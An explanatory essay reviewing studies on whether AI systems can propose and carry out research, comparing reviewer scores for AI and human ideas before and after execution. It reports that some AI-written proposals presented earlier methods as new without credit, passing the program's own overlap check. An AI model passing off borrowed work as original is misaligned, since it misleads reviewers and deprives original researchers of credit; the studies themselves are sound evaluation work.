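On the novelty scale, 5 meant that an idea differed too little from earlier work for a new paper, and 6 meant that it probably differed enough. The AI's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Its lead in excitement was significant when they counted by review or by reviewer, but when they counted by idea, it was significant only for the group of AI ideas that Si had chosen. The small differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could all be due to chance, as could the difference in overall score between the human ideas and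 the AI's own top-ranked ones.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their ratings of excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). An idea that sounded new and exciting therefore scored well even if the reviewer doubted it could be carried out.

The reviewers also often disagreed with one another. The researchers split each idea's reviewers in half and checked whether the two halves placed the same ideas near the top and bottom. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 66% in a similar test at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where reviewers read finished papers.

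### A hundred hours of work on each idea

For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited other researchers to carry out some of these ideas. Each recruit named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without being told who had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets, with the organisers' approval, but not the proposed method. Forty-three people finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea, spending an average of 103 hours each.

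Fifty-eight expert reviewers then read the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. Each project received four or five reviews. Human researchers had written all 43 papers, so the AI's prose could no longer influence the reviewers. This controls for writing style better than the rewriting did, although the papers still varied with their writers' skill.

| Score | Human ideas, before → after | Change | AI ideas, before → after | Change |
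|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The second reviewers may have been stricter in general, since they were judging finished papers. Comparing the two changes removes any strictness that applied equally to both kinds of idea:

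difference in change = change for AI ideas − change for human ideas

After the ideas were carried out, the average effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for the AI's ideas and 0.05 points for the human ideas, a difference of 1.83 points. The AI's ideas fell significantly further on all four scores, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025. They had also scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four before the work began.

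The human ideas' lead after the projects were carried out is much less certain. If each idea counts once, none of the four differences is significant, and the lowest p-value is 0.175. Si and colleagues do find significant differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score if each of the 181 reviews counts separately. But four reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about AI ideas, because a project that went badly will disappoint all four reviewers. Summaries can easily omit this uncertainty. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), for example, reports that reviewers rated the finished human projects higher and doesn't mention that the difference could be due to chance.

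The human ideas also scored poorly. On the overall scale, 4 meant rejection by a major conference and 3 meant a clear rejection, so the average project of either kind would have been rejected.

### Luck, altered plans and abandoned projects

Some of the drop in the AI ideas' scores was probably due to chance. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had started with higher scores than AI ideas in general. They scored 6.00 for effectiveness, for example, while the AI's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.48. The 19 human ideas had started slightly below the human average, at 4.83 compared with 5.10. Chance has a large effect on first scores based on two to four reviews, and ideas that score high by luck tend to score lower when new people rate them.

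If that whole head start was luck, it accounts for about 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference in effectiveness, about 0.65 of the 1.35-point difference in overall score, and only about 0.1 of the 1.04-point difference in novelty. At least half of the difference therefore remains on every score, though with 43 ideas some of the remaining differences might not be statistically significant.

The researchers who carried out the ideas also changed them, making an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each AI idea. Most changes were harmless, such as using a newer model or filling in a missing setting, and one was unavoidable because the AI had proposed a dataset that doesn't exist. The most damaging kind of change was replacing human evaluation of the results with automatic scoring to save time and money, which happened to six AI ideas and no human ones.

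One such idea, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", was to have native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers. A first-round reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The second-round version used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. However, these changes don't explain the extra fall in the AI ideas' scores, which is slightly larger when all six changed ideas are left out. It may also be fair to mark the ideas down for needing such changes, because the instructions had asked for projects that someone could finish in three months.

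The researchers who carried out AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, and those who carried out human ideas spent 113. The shorter time may have made the papers on AI ideas weaker, or the AI ideas may have been weaker to begin with and required less work. Reviewers gave both groups' code the same quality rating and found their papers about equally faithful to the original plans, which makes it less likely that the researchers were careless with the AI ideas.

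Another 23 people started a project and didn't finish. One had an idea too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons. If people gave up more easily on bad ideas, and one source produced more bad ideas, the finished projects would make that source look better than it was.

### Ideas that only sounded new

The fall in novelty scores is the most revealing of the four. Experiments can show that a method doesn't work, but they can't make it less original. The people who carried out the ideas also kept the methods the same, so the reviewers' impression must have changed.

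The second reviewers could count papers up to December 2024 as earlier work, while the first could count them only up to July. Five more months of papers might have made some ideas look less original. But the human ideas kept their novelty score, so for this to explain the drop, the new papers would have had to overlap with the AI's ideas in particular. Disappointing results may also have lowered the novelty score unfairly, since reviewers who dislike a paper tend to mark it down on everything. The changes in novelty and overall score had a correlation of 0.81, which fits this explanation.

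The remaining possibility is that the first reviewers mistook unfamiliar wording for new ideas. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested this by telling 13 experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts examined 50 AI-written research documents: 36 new proposals written with Si and colleagues' program, four published examples from Si and colleagues, and ten papers from another system. In 12 of the 50 (24%), the experts found that the method matched earlier work or borrowed a significant part of it without credit, and the original researchers confirmed this. Two of the four published examples were among the 12.

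All 12 proposals had passed the program's own check for overlap with existing papers. A reviewer with half an hour could easily miss the overlap too, especially if the proposal renamed the old method. But Gupta and Pruthi didn't ask anyone to search human proposals the same way, so we don't know how often those overlap with existing papers. Reviewers in the first study often complained that human ideas made only small changes to existing techniques. Those writers may have lost points for novelty by saying openly what they were building on.

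### How well the first scores predicted the second

The first reviewers were accurate on average about the human ideas, expecting an effectiveness of 4.83 when the finished projects scored 4.78. But they could not tell which ideas would do better. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02 across the 19 human ideas and 0.17 across the 24 AI ideas. For overall scores, the correlations were 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas.

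These figures are rough because they come from only 24 ideas. A correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest ability to predict success. The low reliability of the first scores would also make such an ability harder to detect. The results are still discouraging for anyone who wants to choose between two proposals based on a few reviews.

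The second review was also a blind rating, with some of the usual weaknesses. A well-written paper may have scored higher than its results deserved, and a clumsy experimenter may have spoiled a good idea. But the second reviewers could see results that the first reviewers had to imagine. One first-round reviewer called an AI proposal worthy of any conference, assuming that the experiments succeeded. In the second round, nearly all the reviewers considered whether the new method had beaten the old one. Second-round reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

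The scores given after the projects were carried out are therefore the better guide to quality, at least for prompting experiments, which are quick and cheap. The AI might do better or worse at proposing research that takes years. No one appears to have repeated the whole comparison with human researchers and a model newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), ten raters with postgraduate degrees scored AI proposals blind. An automated system then turned the same ideas into short research notes, and an AI judge compared the notes. This saves the 100 hours a researcher would spend on each idea, but it relies on the system to carry out the idea faithfully. When Si and colleagues built a program for this in 2024, it often skipped or changed steps, which made its results misleading.

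### Papers that AI systems wrote by themselves

More recent tests have AI systems carry out the research as well as propose it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes how reviewers for a workshop at a leading AI conference in 2025 blindly assessed three papers generated by The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 is a weak accept. The researchers withdrew it as planned, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers fell short of acceptance.

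Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that blind conference review is a poor test of AI systems that do research. Reviewers have little time and often don't know the subject well. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes, much as chatbot developers can test many private versions on an arena. The AI Scientist's developers did report their two failures.

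Kirgis and colleagues gave up blinding so that they could use assessors who knew the questions thoroughly. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to an AI agent, a program that works through a long task by itself, built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further money for computing. Researchers who had written the original submissions then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. One paper received a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

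These assessors were far from blind. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months answering the same questions in their own way, and had co-written the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the evaluation's leading researchers were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. An AI label lowers people's ratings of stories and poems, and it may have lowered the ratings of these papers too.

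The label is unlikely to explain the whole verdict, because anyone could see several of the faults. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread. One had no figures in its main text, while the researchers' own paper on the question had 15. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work.

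An AI reviewer that saw only the finished text never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. This is limited support, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's agent software. They report that the agent made most of the same mistakes but found more realistic data. Two research questions are too few to show how often agents fail, and the team plans further tests with newer models.

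The agents' low grades also don't mean that their ideas were bad. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong later, when their first small experiments failed and they settled for narrower, less interesting claims instead of starting again. Si and colleagues had people carry out the AI's ideas, which separated the quality of an idea from the AI's skill in pursuing it. An expert who read only the agents' opening plans, without knowing who wrote them, might have scored them well.
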